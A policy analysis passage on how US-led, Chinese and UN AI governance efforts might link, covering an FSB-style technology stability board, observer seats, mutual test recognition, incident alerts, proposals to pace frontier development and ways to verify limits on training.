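Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. In September he said a similar global body for "technology stability" would make sense. The Canadian Press reported that his AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts on 22 September, four days after talking to other G20 countries about AI safety. Solomon said the board would evaluate AI models before their release. Canada does not appear to have published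 a membership list, a budget or draft rules since then.

The FSB itself does something different. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to coordinate financial rules. It has no founding treaty and its decisions do not bind members legally, but members commit to carrying out agreed standards and to letting other members review them. A review of one country runs roughly as follows:

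1. The country's authorities answer a detailed questionnaire.
2. A small team of officials from other members drafts a report with the FSB's staff.
3. A committee of members discusses the draft with the country's officials.
4. The full membership approves the report, and the FSB publishes it with recommendations.

A critical report can embarrass a finance ministry and worry investors. The reviewers can also draw on assessments by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, so they don't have to rely only on what the country tells them.

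China is a member of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with seats for its finance ministry, central bank and financial regulator. In 2015 the FSB reviewed China's oversight of risks to the whole financial system and of lending outside ordinary banks. The FSB began as the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 created in 1999. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 turned the forum into the FSB and brought in China and other large emerging economies.

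A board that copied the membership of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would include China from the start. A board started by the G7 alone would resemble the FSB's narrower predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum of 1999, and might expand only after a crisis, as happened in finance.

Solomon's board would also ask much more of its members than the FSB does. The FSB reviews a country's rules but does not inspect individual banks. Evaluating unreleased models would require the United States and China to give an international body access to some of their most closely guarded technology, and neither is likely to agree to that soon. A board modeled more closely on the FSB would review governments instead. Reviewers could ask whether a country has an office that tests frontier models, whether it has legal powers, and how quickly it can respond to an incident. Both countries could answer most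 of those questions without revealing anything about a particular model.

Such reviews would be slow, and developers release new models every few months. The delay matters less if reviewers assess institutions, which change more slowly than models. The larger obstacle is that AI has very few agreed standards to review countries against, whereas the FSB had agreed standards for finance.

The FSB has begun to discuss AI itself. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, called on governments to support the safe release of frontier models as a priority, mainly because of the risk of cyberattacks (FSB, 2026). So, at least in banking, American and Chinese officials already share a forum concerned with how companies release their models.

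### Four smaller links

MacCarthy and Schonander advise against linking the tracks directly. They want exchanges between American and Chinese experts to grow into a wider network with no regulatory role, while WAICO and any US-led coalition continue separately. That would protect technical work from arguments over membership. It also leaves room for practical links, as long as none becomes a negotiation over who sets the rules.

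**Observer seats** are the simplest link, although no government appears to have proposed exchanging them. WAICO's Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The institute network is neither, so it probably could not take a seat, but the UK, which coordinates it, could apply as a state. If the network admitted observers in return, it would learn more from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's testers than from WAICO officials. Observers often change nothing, but a seat requires little of either side, and the network let individual Chinese experts into some of its sessions in 2024 without offering China membership.

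**Recognition of selected tests** has more support. António Guterres called in Shanghai for mutually recognised standards, and the Chinese backers of the QiuSuo benchmarks want other countries to accept the benchmarks' results. Governments could start by testing an open-weight model on public questions, so that each side can check the other's work.

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai sends London 1,000 answers with its marks, and a tenth of the marks are wrong. If London re-marks 30 answers at random, the chance that it finds no error is about:

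0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

London would therefore have about a 96 per cent chance of noticing a problem. If only 1 per cent of the marks were wrong, that chance would fall to about 26 per cent, and London would have to re-mark about 260 answers to raise it to 95 per cent. These checks reveal careless marking but not whether a laboratory chose easy questions, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions first. Closed models would also raise the problems of independence, secrecy and liability that make full mutual recognition difficult.

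**Incident alerts** have the strongest political support, since Washington and Beijing have already agreed on a channel. EconoTimes reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. The published terms don't define an incident.

The channel also leaves out other countries. If Beijing warned Washington about a flaw in a model that hospitals in Kenya and Japan were using, those countries would depend on one of the two governments to tell them. Nuclear safety offers a precedent for a wider warning system. Five months after Chernobyl in 1986, countries adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others, directly or through the IAEA, of a nuclear accident that could affect them. An AI version would need a published threshold for when governments must give notice, an office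 staffed at all hours, and a rule about passing warnings on.

Governments may fear that an alert will reveal a weakness to an adversary. They could reduce that risk by saying which systems are in danger and what to switch off, without explaining how the attack works. Even a limited message might help an attacker work out the rest, so some governments would still hesitate.

**A shared scientific assessment** would not need a new body, because the UN already has a panel on AI. The institute network and Chinese laboratories could give the panel published results in the same format, and the panel could report where those results agree. China could take part without anyone having to recognise its tests. An annual report will lag behind the newest models, and the panel has no right to see unreleased ones. The panel could still settle questions that change more slowly and are delaying the other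 links, such as what counts as a serious incident.

### Could companies slow down without China?

In autumn 2026 the heads of two leading American developers proposed ways to slow frontier development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would control the pace of development, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

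The first two steps don't require China's agreement, but they depend on how far ahead American companies are. In the spring, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, estimated that China was about eight months behind. If American companies waited 60 to 90 days before each new generation and Chinese companies did not slow down, three or four waits would use up that lead.

That calculation assumes that the waits add directly to development time and that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* disputes the second assumption, arguing that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they draw on would be less capable. On that view, the US could start with domestic rules and extend them internationally later.

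Amodei proposes to protect the lead with export controls, which is why Chinese critics dislike the plan. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called his September essay proof that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants restrictions meant to hold China back, yet accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation.

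Xiang has identified a real tension, but it has not stopped all cooperation. Two weeks after the essay, Beijing agreed to the incident channel while the export controls were still in place. But a warning system requires far less of China than a limit on its models would, so the agreement is weak evidence that Beijing would accept Amodei's third step.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different approach. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). A Chinese company could in principle sign such an agreement, though it would probably want its government's approval first. If the main Chinese developers stayed out, the signatories would face the same shrinking lead as under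 Amodei's plan.

### How could anyone check?

OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Anyone can calculate it for an open-weight model, so outsiders could check many Chinese models without permission. They could not check models that companies kept to themselves, where a breach would matter most. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

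Checking a limit on training would be harder still. Satellites and electricity records can help to show that a large data centre exists, and inspectors could count its chips, but none of this shows whether the operator is using the chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would also need records of what the chips had computed and a way to confirm that nobody had altered those records. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do some of this work in American companies, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on evaluators invited by those companies.

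Nuclear arms control suggests that rivals can build such tools together. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to verify it. The comparison is imperfect, because a training run does not produce seismic waves that can be detected thousands of kilometres away, as a nuclear explosion does.

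IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that, before there is anything to verify, the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and countries with AI institutes develop the verification technology together. Developing it together would give the institute network a direct part in any later agreement with China. There may be no time for these preparations in a crisis. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that a president would have to decide quickly and use whatever was ready, without years to build up a technical bureaucracy.

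### Which links need the least trust?

The table starts with the links that need the least trust and secrecy.

| Link | Trust required | What a government might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific assessment | Low, since scientists work from published evidence | Almost nothing |
| Observer seats | Low | Little, if sensitive sessions stay closed |
| FSB-style reviews of governments | Moderate, since officials must accept criticism from rivals | Gaps in its own oversight |
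| Incident alerts | Moderate, since each side must believe the other's warnings | That a weakness exists |
| Recognition of selected tests | Moderate for open-weight models, high for closed ones | Test questions, logs and possibly model access |
| A board that tests unreleased models | Very high | What its companies' next models can do |
| Verified limits on development | Very high | Activity inside data centres, and training methods |

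Incident alerts look like the best link to work on now, because they could prevent harm without revealing much, and the two governments with the most advanced developers have already accepted the idea. The easiest links, such as UN reports, are less useful because they can't be used to stop a release or warn a hospital.

### What to watch through 2027

New declarations and longer membership lists will be weak evidence that the tracks are linking up, since governments have joined groups on both tracks without giving up much. Decisions by governments to spend money or give up some secrecy or freedom of action will be stronger evidence.

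| When | Event | Sign of convergence | Sign of division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 leaders meet in Miami | The US and China publish a threshold for incident alerts | Either side makes the channel depend on tariffs or chips |
| Early 2027 | The US begins its G7 presidency | Its programme includes sharing incident information beyond the G7 | It promotes a coalition that excludes China |
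| May 2027 | The UN dialogue meets in New York | Both governments send senior officials and support a third session | One of them stays away |
| During 2027 | WAICO's Council begins work | It publishes its voting rules and admits a G7 country as an observer | Washington makes countries choose between WAICO and Pax Silica |
| During 2027 | The institute network works on testing agents | A Chinese laboratory repeats one of its tests and both sides publish the results | The US restricts more Chinese testing bodies |
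| During 2027 | Canada develops its technology stability board | China receives an invitation to the talks | The plan becomes a G7 body with no route for others to join |

Outsiders will find the incident channel the hardest to judge, because a year without a public alert could also mean that the channel worked and both governments kept the warning secret. A published record of drills would at least show that someone responds when the channel is used.
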